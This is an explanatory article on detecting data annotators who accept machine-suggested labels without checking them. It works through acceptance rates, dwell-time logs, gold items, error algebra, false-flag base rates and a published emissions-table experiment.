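# Detecting rubber-stamping of machine suggestions from acceptance rates and time logs

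## Machine suggestions, rubber-stamping and what the logs record

Data annotation means labelling raw material, such as texts, images or tables, to train or test a machine-learning model or to count what the material contains. On many projects, a model now first suggests a label for each item, and the annotator accepts or corrects the suggestion. This is called pre-annotation or model-assisted labelling.

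Machine suggestions are attractive because checking an answer should take less work than finding one. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, describe the annotator's role as shifting from creation to verification and refinement. But an annotator who skips verification still hands in a full set of labels, most of them right if the model is good, whereas one who skips the work on a blank form hands in a blank form. Rubber-stamping means accepting suggestions without examining the item well enough to notice an error. A manager who wants to detect it has to rely mostly on the labelling software's records.

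### One suggestion, four outcomes

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a screen that makes a good running example. The annotator sees a table from a company report that lists greenhouse-gas emissions for 2019 and 2020 in three "scopes": direct emissions from operations, emissions from purchased electricity, and other indirect emissions along the value chain. Text next to the table gives the company's 2020 Scope 3 emissions as 533, "according to the AI". The annotator clicks "Correct", or clicks "Incorrect" and enters another value.

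Checking this properly takes several steps. The annotator finds the Scope 3 row, follows it across to the 2020 column and reads the number. The annotator then checks the number against the rules at the foot of the screen: it must cover the whole company, be an absolute amount and not a percentage, and be in tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent. If the right answer is 533, a machine that proposed 869 would have picked up the 2019 figure from the same row, a mistake that is easy to make and to miss.

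The suggestion is right or wrong, and the annotator accepts or rejects it:

| | Suggestion right (533) | Suggestion wrong (869) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator accepts | The right value stays | Undercorrection: the wrong value stays |
| Annotator rejects | Overcorrection: the annotator throws out a right value | The annotator catches the error |

The basic measures all come from this table. The acceptance rate is the share of all items on which the annotator leaves the suggestion unchanged (the top row). The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the annotator accepts (using only the right-hand column), and the overcorrection rate is the share of right suggestions that the annotator rejects (using only the left-hand column). Suggestion accuracy is the share of suggestions that are correct, so it describes the machine rather than the annotator.

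An acceptance rate can look normal even when an annotator misses many of the machine's errors. Suppose an annotator reviews 100 tables and the machine is right on 90 of them. The annotator accepts 87 of the 90 right suggestions and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 91%, close to the machine's accuracy of 90%. The overcorrection rate is 3 in 90, or about 3%, but the undercorrection rate is 4 in 10, or 40%. A manager with no trusted labels sees only the totals, 91 accepted and 9 rejected, and cannot compute the overcorrection or undercorrection rate.

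The table simplifies what annotators do. An annotator can reject 869 and then type 353, which counts as a caught error in the table even though the dataset still receives a wrong value. Many suggestions also have several parts. In the video task that Gutiérrez and colleagues studied, the machine proposed stretches of footage with start times, end times and labels, and the annotator could move a boundary, change a label, or split, merge or delete a segment. They therefore counted segments "accepted unchanged" separately from each kind of edit. If only unchanged segments count as accepted, an annotator who moves every boundary slightly and never questions a label has an acceptance rate of zero.

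What an acceptance rate measures also depends on how the suggestion reaches the annotator. On the emissions screen, accepting takes a click. *Potato 2.0* (Jurgens, Chen and Iyer, 2026) describes Potato, an open-source annotation platform that can fill in the form with a model's predictions before the annotator opens the item. The annotator then accepts by moving on. Potato can also show a suggestion only when the annotator asks for help. The acceptance rate then covers only the items on which someone wanted help, probably the harder ones, so it is not comparable with a rate from a project that shows a suggestion every time.

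Some projects prevent rubber-stamping by having annotators make their own judgment before they see the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels the attributes of speakers in several languages, takes this approach. The drawback is that annotators do the whole job by hand, so they lose the time that suggestions are meant to save.

### Not looking, being swayed, and agreeing

Suppose the suggestion is 533 and three annotators click "Correct", so the software stores the same label for each of them. The first never looked at the table. The second saw that the 533 in the sentence also appeared in the table's Scope 3 row, and checked nothing else. The third checked the row, the column, the unit and the rules before agreeing.

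If the suggestion is instead 869, the annotator who never looks still clicks "Correct". The annotator who was matching numbers may well do the same, because 869 appears in the Scope 3 row, one column to the left. The careful annotator types 533. Wrong suggestions can therefore distinguish the careful annotator from the other two, but they do little to distinguish an annotator who never looks from one who looks and is swayed. Time spent might distinguish those two, if the one who looked took noticeably longer.

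Psychologists have several names for what happens to the swayed annotator. One is anchoring, which Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, explain as a bias towards the first option a person meets, especially a plausible one. Another is automation bias, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of artificial intelligence in clinical reasoning, defines as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Not looking is closer to what researchers on aircraft and control rooms call complacency, in which the operator stops monitoring a machine that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of that research, links complacency to conditions in which several tasks compete for the operator's attention. It also notes that researchers had typically studied complacency and automation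 bias separately, and proposes a single attention-based model for both.

The boundary is also blurred in practice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a paper on software that warns doctors about drug errors, describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people follow a wrong recommendation even though they have opened the information that shows it is wrong. So a record that an annotator scrolled to the bottom of the table shows that the bottom was on the screen, but it is little evidence that the annotator took in what was there.

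Rubber-stamping, as defined above, includes every case of not looking and some cases of being swayed. An annotator who stops at the first matching number has not examined the item well enough, so that counts. It does not count when an annotator reads the right cell, sees 533, and still accepts the machine's 869 on the assumption that it must be right, because the mistake was in judgment rather than examination. Careful checking doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Some of the errors that Beck and colleagues planted were numbers that the task's definitions ruled out, and a careful annotator who misunderstands the definition will accept such a number after a long look.

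A manager would want to respond differently in each case. An annotator who never looks may need a warning or better pay per item, or may need to be replaced. If the screen swayed the annotator, changing the layout or the order in which things appear is more promising than replacing the annotator, because the same screen may sway the next person. An annotator who misread a definition needs a clearer one. An annotator who checked and agreed has done the job, and marking them as a rubber-stamper is a serious mistake on a platform where a flag can lead to lost pay or lost access to work.

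### Why the machine's errors are worse with a signature on them

Users of model-labeled data expect some labels to be wrong. But once a person has nominally checked a wrong label, it enters the dataset as a human judgment. If 869 goes into the file as verified, a model trained on the file learns to read the wrong column. Beck and colleagues describe a recursive cycle in which people working with today's models produce the training data for the next ones, so the errors they accept can become embedded.

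Testing also suffers when a team measures its model against labels that annotators made by reviewing that same model's output. Wherever an annotator accepted an error, the label is wrong, and the model is marked correct for repeating it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that reviewed labels can inflate a model's measured performance for this reason, even when several people have looked at every item.

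The usual safeguard is to give each item to two or more annotators and measure how often they agree. When people work independently, agreement is decent evidence of quality, because careless people tend to make different mistakes, such as reading the wrong row or column, or mistyping. That reasoning fails when annotators see the same suggestions, because two annotators who accept everything agree on every item, however bad the suggestions are.

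Statistical corrections do not help here. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It corrects for agreement that arises by chance, but not for agreement that arises because two people saw the same suggestion. Potato's *Quality Control Features* rates an alpha of 0.8 or more as "reliable for most purposes", and two people rubber-stamping the same suggestions would easily reach that level.

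Some of the extra agreement is genuine, though. When nobody can say to the second when an event in a video clip begins, annotators' start times vary more or less at random, and Gutiérrez and colleagues count it as a gain if a suggestion removes that variation. They worry about losing real differences in interpretation, such as whether some behaviour is "abnormal" at all. Where reasonable people differ, there may be no right answer to head the table's columns, and then undercorrection has no clear meaning.

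Rubber-stamped errors can even enter the answer key. A gold item is a test item, mixed in with the ordinary work, whose correct label the project already knows. Potato has an option that turns an ordinary item into a gold item once enough annotators agree on it, for instance three out of three. Raters that a project has declared to be machines do not count towards the three because, according to the documentation, tools that share a reference database "make the same mistakes". People who agree with the tools do count, so three rubber-stampers could promote 869 to the answer key, and a careful annotator who then typed 533 would fail the test.

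### What a labelling tool stores

An audit needs at least the suggestion the annotator saw, the final label, the times the item was opened and submitted, any edits in between, and the result if it was a gold item. Annotation tools differ a good deal in how much of this they keep. Potato's *Behavioral Tracking and Analytics* describes the fullest record. Label Studio, also open source, keeps less, and a sample record in Prodigy's documentation contains less still.

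| Field | Potato | Label Studio | Prodigy (sample record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Options shown, with times of request and reply | Model predictions, with model version and score | The label in question |
| Final label | Label, and whether the annotator took the suggestion | Annotation result | An answer such as "accept" |
| Opening time | Start time for each item | Total labelling time in seconds | Not in the record |
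| Submission time | End time for each item | Creation and update times | One timestamp |
| Edits | Each change, with old value, new value and source | An ID that carries over from a prediction to the label made from it | Not in the record |
| Gold result | Pass or fail, by annotator | A flag for ground-truth labels | Not in the record |

Potato also keeps an interaction log of the annotator's clicks, keyboard shortcuts, movement between items, time spent on each part of the form, and scroll depth. For every label change, the log records whether the label was chosen by hand, came with the form, or came from an accepted suggestion.

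That detail matters more than it might seem. In the sample record that Potato's documentation prints, the annotator selects "positive" by hand two and a half seconds after opening the item. Seven and a half seconds later the same annotator asks for a suggestion, receives "positive", and accepts it. A bare acceptance rate would count this item with all the others on which the annotator took the machine's label. The sequence of events makes it a case of independent agreement. (The record is only an illustration of the format, but nothing about it is far-fetched.)

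When records contain less detail, an auditor has to guess. Label Studio lists predictions in the task record, and its own example has two from different model versions, so the auditor must find out separately which of them, if either, the annotator saw. If each item has only one timestamp, as in the Prodigy sample, the auditor can estimate time only by subtracting one submission time from the next, which doesn't distinguish a break from time spent on the item.

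A tool that stores both ends of the interval still has to choose which clock to use. For its timed checks, Potato measures the time from when the server sends the item to when it receives the answer, and does not rely on the duration reported by the annotator's browser. It logs any large difference between the two durations. Neither measurement shows whether the annotator was reading or had switched to another window.

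Managers draw three signals from these fields. The acceptance rate is suspicious when an annotator changes fewer suggestions than expected from the machine's known error rate. Dwell time, the logged time between an item's appearance and the annotator's submission, is suspicious when it is too short for anyone to have read the item. Performance on gold items, which have known answers, is suspicious when the annotator gets them wrong, especially if the machine's suggestion was also wrong, since a rubber-stamper gets every gold item right when the suggestion is right.

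Potato's documentation includes a short script that uses such signals to flag annotators. It flags anyone who spends under two seconds on more than half of the items, makes fewer than two recorded interactions on more than half, or changes no label on more than 80%. If a good model has already filled in the form, a careful annotator who reads every item and agrees with nearly all of the suggestions could meet the last condition.

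## What an acceptance rate can and cannot show

An acceptance rate means little without knowing how often the machine is right. A manager can compare an annotator's acceptance rate with the accuracy of the suggestions instead of applying a fixed limit, such as the 80% in Potato's script. This works better, but it can still flag good annotators and pass bad ones, as a few lines of algebra show.

### The acceptance formula

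Let p be the suggestion accuracy, o the overcorrection rate and u the undercorrection rate. Right suggestions make up a share p of the items, and the annotator accepts all of them except the share o. Wrong suggestions make up the other 1 − p, and the annotator accepts a share u of those. The acceptance rate A is the sum:

A = p(1 − o) + (1 − p)u

Subtracting p from both sides gives the gap between acceptance and accuracy:

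A − p = (1 − p)u − p·o

The term (1 − p)u is the share of all items that are missed errors, and p·o is the share that are correct suggestions the annotator rejected. The gap is the first share minus the second. In the earlier example, the annotator who reviewed 100 emissions tables missed 4 errors and rejected 3 correct values, which gave an acceptance rate of 91% against an accuracy of 90%. An annotator who missed 1 error and rejected no correct values would also have an acceptance rate of 91%, as would one who missed all 10 errors and rejected 9 correct values.

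The more accurate the machine, the less overcorrection it takes to offset missed errors in the acceptance rate. The two terms cancel when u, the share of wrong suggestions accepted, is p/(1 − p) times o, the share of right suggestions rejected, where p is the machine's accuracy. That ratio is 9 when the machine is right 90% of the time and 49 when it is right 98% of the time. At 98%, an annotator who rejects 1% of the right suggestions could miss 49% of the errors and still have an acceptance rate equal to the machine's accuracy.

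When A is above p, missed errors must account for the excess, so u is at least (A − p)/(1 − p). If p is 0.90, an annotator who accepts 92% of suggestions has missed at least 20% of the errors, one who accepts 98% has missed at least 80%, and one who accepts everything has missed them all. The formula gives no useful upper limit on u. An annotator who accepts 90% of suggestions, or even 80%, may have caught every error or none. Given enough items and a good estimate of p, a manager can therefore learn something from a rate close to 100%, but very little about missed errors from a rate at or below p.

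### "Acceptance above accuracy" as a definition

Researchers who study how people use machine advice have used this comparison to define over-reliance. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, list three published ways of identifying over-reliance from acceptance rates. The first is to check whether the acceptance rate is higher than the machine's accuracy. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the same threshold, calling acceptance above accuracy over-reliance and acceptance below it under-reliance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models in software work, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing", regardless of the documented process.

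The first definition is sound as a description of totals, since acceptance above accuracy means that some errors got through, but it is a poor rule for finding people who don't check. Suppose an annotator catches eight errors in ten and never rejects a correct suggestion, working with a machine that is right 90% of the time. Then u is 0.2 and o is 0, so A is 0.92 and the rule flags the annotator. A colleague who misses four errors in ten and also rejects 5% of the correct suggestions has an acceptance rate of 89.5% and isn't flagged. Yet the first annotator handled 98% of the items correctly, and the colleague only 91.5%.

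The rule flags everyone who never rejects a correct suggestion but misses some errors. Such people are probably common, because rejecting a suggestion on the emissions screen means finding and typing another value, and few annotators will do that without a reason.

Under the second definition in Figliè and colleagues' list, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. Oddly, a rubber-stamper who accepts everything would not count as over-reliant, because they accept both kinds equally often. Neither would the participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), who adopted the machine's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. The third definition takes into account what people would have answered alone. It compares how often they accept a wrong suggestion when they would have been right with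 how often they accept a right one when they would have been wrong.

Many researchers use a simpler measure than any of the three. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 measured over-reliance as people's acceptance of wrong advice, which is close to the undercorrection rate. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a narrower version that counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the machine's. Both versions require knowing which suggestions were wrong.

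The choice of definition matters for individual cases too. Suppose an annotator who would have misread the table unaided and written 869 accepts the machine's suggestion of 869. Raees and Papangelis describe three schools of measurement that treat this case differently. The oldest counts it as over-reliance, because the annotator accepted a wrong suggestion. Another leaves it out, because the annotator's own answer matched the machine's. A smaller third school calls it "detrimental reliance".

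### Agreement and reliance

An acceptance rate measures how often the annotator's final answer matches the machine's, but people can match a machine without relying on it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore distinguishes two measures. The agreement fraction, which is the same as the acceptance rate, is the share of all decisions that match the machine's. The switch fraction is how often the person changed to the machine's answer when the two first disagreed.

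In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's reliance level as the probability that they follow the machine's recommendation when it differs from their own. They add that this probability is undefined when the two agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise holds that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the advice.

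Annotators with the same acceptance rate can rely on the machine to very different degrees. For example, two annotators might each label 100 tables by hand before seeing any suggestions. The first reaches the machine's value on 85 tables and, after seeing the suggestions, switches to the machine's value on 9 of the other 15, which is a reliance level of 60%. The second reaches the machine's value on 94 tables and never switches, which is a reliance level of zero. Both end with an acceptance rate of 94%.

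Experimenters can tell these two people apart because they usually ask for an answer before showing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. A labelling tool that shows the suggestion from the start has no first answer to record. Projects that use such a tool therefore can't calculate most of the research measures unless annotators judge at least some items before seeing the suggestion, which takes more time.

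### Different conduct, same rate

An acceptance rate equal to the machine's accuracy does not show that an annotator is doing good work. If the machine is right 90% of the time, an annotator who rejects every wrong suggestion and no correct ones will accept 90% of suggestions, but so will an annotator who reads nothing and rejects one in ten at random.

The results are very different. Of 100 items, the random rejecter accepts 81 right suggestions and 9 wrong ones, and rejects 9 right and 1 wrong. That makes 82 items handled rightly. A rubber-stamper who accepts everything handles 90 rightly, so rejecting at random is worse for the data than not rejecting at all, although it looks much better in the manager's report. Here are some invented annotators working with the same machine, on 100 items with 10 wrong suggestions:

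| Conduct | Acceptance rate | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected | Items handled rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error, rejects nothing else | 90% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 90% | 4 | 4 | 92 |
| Rejects one in ten at random, unread | 90% | 9 | 9 | 82 |
| Rejects only right suggestions | 90% | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Accepts everything, unread | 100% | 10 | 0 | 90 |

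Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general results behind this table for yes-or-no decisions. A person who cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and accepts a share A of them, will on average be right on A·p + (1 − A)(1 − p) of the items, which is never more than the machine's own accuracy. They also derive the range of final accuracies that fit a given acceptance rate. With p and A both at 90%, the range runs from 80% to 100%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a machine that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. That person's final accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. No acceptance rate gives a wider range than one equal to the machine's accuracy, which is a problem for the common rule, because it treats an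 annotator with that rate as beyond suspicion.

If anything, the formula overestimates the accuracy of an annotator who rejects suggestions at random. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, but on the emissions screen the annotator has to enter a number, and someone who hasn't read the table will almost certainly enter a wrong one. The one rejection in 100 that happens to catch a wrong value then doesn't correct it, and the file ends up with 81 right values instead of 82.

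This behaviour has at least one precedent outside labelling. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of subjects used probability matching, which means they responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true. Only about 10% used an all-or-nothing strategy. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe probability matching as an extreme case of a general tendency to spread one's choices even when that lowers the overall reward. An annotator who has noticed that the model errs about one time in ten might well start rejecting about one suggestion in ten. But responding to an alarm is a different task from checking a table, and we can't tell from the alarm results how many annotators do this.

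The people in the table differ in how well they tell a wrong suggestion from a right one. In signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, the measure of this ability is sensitivity, written d′. It equals Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), where Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If the signal is an error by the machine, the hit rate is 1 − u and the false-alarm rate is o. The annotator in the second row has a d′ of about 2, and the random rejecter has a d′ of zero. Sensitivity is separate from the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before deciding that the signal is there.

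Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used both measures in an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations from a simulated assistant that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those who worked alone. So a team could add suggestions to a task, see no change in overall accuracy, and still make a different mix of errors. To compute either measure for how people check suggestions, a manager again has to know u and o separately.

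Guo and colleagues make a similar split in terms of payoffs. They compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the machine equally often but on the best possible items, and call the difference discrimination loss. The remaining shortfall, reliance loss, comes from following the machine too often or too seldom. A manager who tells annotators to reject more suggestions is addressing reliance loss, but someone like the random rejecter has only discrimination loss. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) concludes that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and that auditors should read individual cases as well as the metrics.

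### How many items it takes

So far we have treated the acceptance rate as exact. In practice, we estimate it from a limited number of items, and with few items a careful annotator can easily accept every suggestion.

Suppose 90% of suggestions are correct (p = 0.90), and an annotator accepts 20% of the wrong ones (u = 0.2) and rejects 2% of the correct ones (o = 0.02). The annotator's acceptance rate is then 0.902. If the items are independent, the chance of accepting 30 in a row is about 4.5%, and the chance of accepting 50 in a row is about 0.6%. A run of 30 acceptances is therefore weak grounds for suspicion, while a run of 50 is fairly strong grounds.

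An unbroken run of acceptances is much weaker evidence of rubber-stamping when the model is better. Let p be 0.98, with u still 0.2 and o now zero. The acceptance rate is 0.984, and this careful annotator accepts 100 suggestions in a row about one time in five. In about two-thirds of those runs, there were no machine mistakes to catch. To bring the chance that a careful annotator accepts everything below 1%, the manager needs 286 items, compared with 45 at the lower accuracy. The statement in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* about an operator who never overrides is reasonable only when the operator has reviewed enough work for the machine to have made several mistakes.

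Most rubber-stampers probably check some items. Suppose each of these two annotators has a colleague who is equally careful on half the items and accepts the other half unread. At 90% suggestion accuracy, the colleague's acceptance rate is 95.1%, against 90.2% for the careful annotator. To catch nine in ten such colleagues while flagging only one careful annotator in twenty, a manager needs about 250 items from each person. At 98% accuracy, the two rates are 99.2% and 98.4%, and the manager needs about 1,600 items from each person. So as models improve, an audit of acceptance rates needs more data to detect the same behaviour.

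These calculations also assume that errors occur at random, but errors often cluster. A model may read every report from one company correctly, then make many mistakes on the next company's because the layout differs. If annotators see the items in that order, even careful ones will have long runs of acceptances more often than the calculations predict. Shuffling the items before assigning them removes most of this problem.

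### Errors in the benchmark

The manager also has to estimate p, usually by checking a sample of suggestions against trusted labels. If the machine is right on 180 of 200 sampled items, the estimate is 90%, with a margin of error of about four points. Suppose an annotator accepts 92% of suggestions. If the machine's true accuracy is 94%, the annotator may have caught every error. If it is 86%, the annotator has missed at least 43% of the errors. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 3,500 trusted labels, and suggestions are meant to avoid that expensive hand labeling.

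An error in p is also worse than an error in one person's acceptance rate, because it skews everyone's results in the same direction. If the estimate of p is too low, the whole team seems to accept too many suggestions. If the trusted labels come from people who saw the same suggestions and let some errors pass, the estimate is too high and hides rubber-stamping. And p can change without notice when the project updates its model or moves on to a harder set of documents.

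An average p may be wrong for a particular annotator even when it is right for the project. For example, one annotator might receive cleanly typed reports, on which the machine is right 97% of the time, while another receives poor scans, on which it is right 80% of the time. If both work in the same way, with u = 0.2 and o = 0.02, their acceptance rates will be 95.7% and 82.4%. A manager who compares these rates with the project's average will suspect the first annotator of rubber-stamping and praise the second.

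Assigning items at random would fix this, if everyone can do every kind of item. Otherwise the manager can adjust for difficulty by estimating the probability that each item's suggestion is right and adding up these probabilities. In another made-up case, one annotator's batch contains 60 clean reports and 40 scans, so the expected number of right suggestions is 60 × 0.97 + 40 × 0.80, or about 90. A second annotator's batch contains 95 clean reports and 5 scans, so the expected number is about 96. Accepting 95 suggestions is then rather high for the first annotator but unremarkable for the second.

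The adjustment is only as accurate as the item probabilities. The model's confidence scores can serve as these probabilities if items that score 0.9 are right nine times in ten, but the manager needs trusted labels to check this. Other annotators' acceptance rates on the same item are easier to get. But if many of those annotators are rubber-stamping, high acceptance rates become the norm, and a careful annotator stands out for accepting fewer suggestions.

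### Testing many people many times

A test that rarely flags a careful annotator by mistake will still regularly produce false flags across a large team. Suppose a project has 200 annotators, all as careful as the one with an acceptance rate of 0.902. The manager checks 30 items from each and flags anyone who accepted them all. Each annotator has a 4.5% chance of being flagged, so the manager should expect about nine false flags.

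Testing one person repeatedly has the same effect. With 50 items a week, the chance of a false flag is about 0.6% in any one week, but about 26% over a year. A manager who searches a log for suspicious stretches runs even more tests, usually without counting them. A log of 1,000 items from the same careful annotator has roughly a 40% chance of containing 50 acceptances in a row.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag among 200 annotators below 5%, each test may have a false-flag rate of at most 0.025%. A flag then requires a run of 81 acceptances where the machine is right 90% of the time, and more than 500 in the example with 98% accuracy. The correction protects careful annotators but lets more rubber-stampers through, particularly those who only do it some of the time. A looser limit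 is sensible if a flag leads to a second look, but harder to defend if it stops someone's pay.

### When there is no right answer

All of this assumes that each suggestion is either right or wrong. Informed people disagree about many labels, such as whether a comment is offensive, and in those cases p, o and u have no clear values. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the usual measures, including agreement and switching, assume that the truth is known and that an answer is simply correct or incorrect.

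People who disagree with the majority may be answering carefully, so a project that treats the majority's view as the truth can wrongly judge them careless. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested filters that score people by comparing them with the other annotators. They used two datasets, one of ratings of harmful language and one of crowdworkers' opinions about their work. Neither involved machine suggestions. In both, everyone had answered every question, and earlier quality checks had identified the spammers, meaning people who gave low-quality answers. The filters often removed genuine dissenters instead of spammers. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of the people, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators.

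They also found that most spammers' answers were distributed like everyone else's. The minority who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas the usual filters are designed to catch erratic answers. A person who copies a good model's suggestions would be even harder to detect this way, because the copied answers vary from item to item much as honest ones do.

On a subjective task, a project can still find out whether its suggestions influence people as a group by hiding them from a random part of the team and comparing the two groups' answers. If 60% of the annotators who see no suggestion call a comment offensive, and 85% of those who see the machine suggest "offensive" do (invented figures), the suggestion has changed about a quarter of the answers. The comparison doesn't show whose answers changed, or whether those people read the comment.

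### How many flagged annotators are careful?

Suppose a manager has dealt with all these problems and has a good test, which flags 90% of rubber-stampers and only 5% of careful annotators. These rates are invented and probably generous. Suppose also that 50 of 1,000 annotators are rubber-stampers.

The test flags 45 of the 50 rubber-stampers. It also flags 5% of the 950 careful annotators, or 47 to 48 people. So just over half of those flagged have done nothing wrong. Careful annotators outnumber rubber-stampers 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces as many flags as catching most of the rubber-stampers.

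The share of flags that are false depends heavily on how common rubber-stamping is. If only 1% of annotators did it, about 85% of the flags from the same test would be false. Real base rates are hard to find. In the datasets that Fleisig and colleagues used, 19 of 123 annotators (15%) and 40 of 207 (19%) counted as spammers. At those rates, around a fifth to a quarter of the flags would be false. But those figures cover several kinds of poor work on tasks without machine suggestions, so they are at best a rough guide to how many people rubber-stamp.

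One way to reduce false flags is to require a second flag, for instance from dwell time. Suppose the second test has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it within each group, so that getting one flag makes the other no more or less likely. Then 40 or 41 of the 45 rubber-stampers with the first flag also get the second, compared with only two or three of the 47 or 48 careful annotators. The share of false flags falls from 51% to about 6%, but the combined test misses 9 or 10 rubber-stampers instead of 5.

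Independence is a lot to ask. A careful annotator who receives an easy batch will accept nearly everything, because nearly everything is right, and will also work fast, because easy items take less time to check. The same luck of the draw sets off both flags. Suppose that half of the careful annotators with the first flag also get the second, while the second still catches 90% of the rubber-stampers that the first one caught. The expected numbers, all illustrative, are as follows:

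| Rule | Rubber-stampers flagged, of 50 | Careful annotators flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| Both flags, independent | 40.5 | 2.4 | 6% |
| Both flags, partly shared cause | 40.5 | 23.8 | 37% |
| Either flag, independent | 49.5 | 92.6 | 65% |

In the extreme case where both flags always fall on the same people, the second adds nothing and the share of false flags stays at 51%. The last row shows a rule that flags anyone who shows at least one warning sign, as Potato's sample script does. In this example, the rule catches nearly every rubber-stamper, but almost two-thirds of the people it flags are careful.

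A manager can check how much two flags overlap. If a closer review has cleared 950 annotators and each flag marks 5% of them, independent flags would both mark only two or three people. If 20 or 30 people have both, the flags have a common cause, and a sensible first step is to try to remove it by adjusting both flags for the difficulty of the batch.

Re-reading some of the flagged person's accepted items gives better evidence than another flag from the same log. If the machine is right 90% of the time, 50 items accepted by a complete rubber-stamper will contain about five errors on average, while 50 accepted by the careful annotator with u = 0.2 and o = 0.02 will contain about one. These counts can still overlap by chance, but they measure missed errors directly, so working quickly on an easy batch does not count against an annotator.

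## Experiments in which the wrong suggestions are known

Researchers know which suggestions are wrong when they write the suggestions themselves or have trusted labels for every item. They can then check whether annotators who accept fewer suggestions or take longer catch more errors.

### The emissions experiment

Beck and colleagues used the emissions screen described earlier in an experiment with 2,784 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person reviewed ten tables. Experts had already labelled the tables, so the researchers knew the right answers. The researchers set the AI's supposed values by hand, and the wrong ones imitated mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

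The experiment varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the other half only had to click "Incorrect". Half saw three right suggestions at the start, and half saw three wrong ones. Half were offered a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards a participant's score, because the first three were part of the manipulation. Everyone saw the same seven, in random order, with four wrong suggestions and three right ones. Participants handled about two-thirds of them correctly on average, compared with the 43% they would have got right by accepting every suggestion unread and the 57% by rejecting every one.

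How often they caught an error depended heavily on what kind of error it was:

| Wrong value | Caught | Who would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelled number, for instance with two digits confused | 82% | Anyone who doesn't look at the table |
| A number from the wrong year or scope | About 77% | Also anyone who only checks that the number appears somewhere |
| A number that the task's definitions rule out | 31% | Also anyone who reads the table but misapplies the rules |

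The last column is inferred, but it gives a rough idea of why people missed errors. Since 18% missed the misspelled number, at most about 18% could have accepted it without reading it. People who only look for a matching number would catch that error but miss a value from the wrong cell. The catch rate for the wrong cell is only about five points lower, so few people seem to have checked only for a matching number.

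Detection dropped sharply for the error involving the definitions, which about 69% of participants missed. If no more than 18% failed to look at the table, then at least 51% looked at it and still accepted a number that the rules exclude. That is about three-quarters of those who missed the error. These figures are approximate because the errors were on different tables, and they assume that participants took similar care over each one. An auditor who tested annotators only with errors of this kind would wrongly mark many of these people as rubber-stampers.

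Participants had even more trouble with one right suggestion, a figure for BlackBerry. To recognise it as right, they had to know the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% handled it correctly. The rest count as overcorrecting, though many of them may have read the table closely.

### Time as a guide to accuracy

Participants' total time barely predicted their accuracy, with a correlation below 0.04. Time spent on the instructions predicted accuracy no better. Participants averaged 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones. They averaged 55 seconds whether or not they handled the suggestion correctly.

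Yet Beck and colleagues also divided the participants into four equal groups by total time and ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitude to AI. In that analysis, slower participants missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions.

Both results can be true, because a correlation calculated on raw seconds is sensitive to extreme times. A participant who leaves the screen open to answer the door may log ten minutes on one table, and a few such people can hide a pattern among the rest. The regression is less affected because it counts that person only as one of the slowest quarter.

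Each person's accuracy was also based on just seven tables, and the undercorrection rate on only four, so luck strongly affected the scores. This pulls correlations towards zero, although averages over hundreds of people can still differ reliably. Slower participants caught more wrong suggestions but rejected more right ones, and these two effects partly cancel in the accuracy score.

Finally, the sample of 2,784 people was so large that even a correlation of 0.04 would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, while accounting for less than 0.2% of the variation in accuracy. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much each of these explanations contributes. In any case, a difference between the slowest and fastest quarters of a large group doesn't justify a judgment about one fast annotator.

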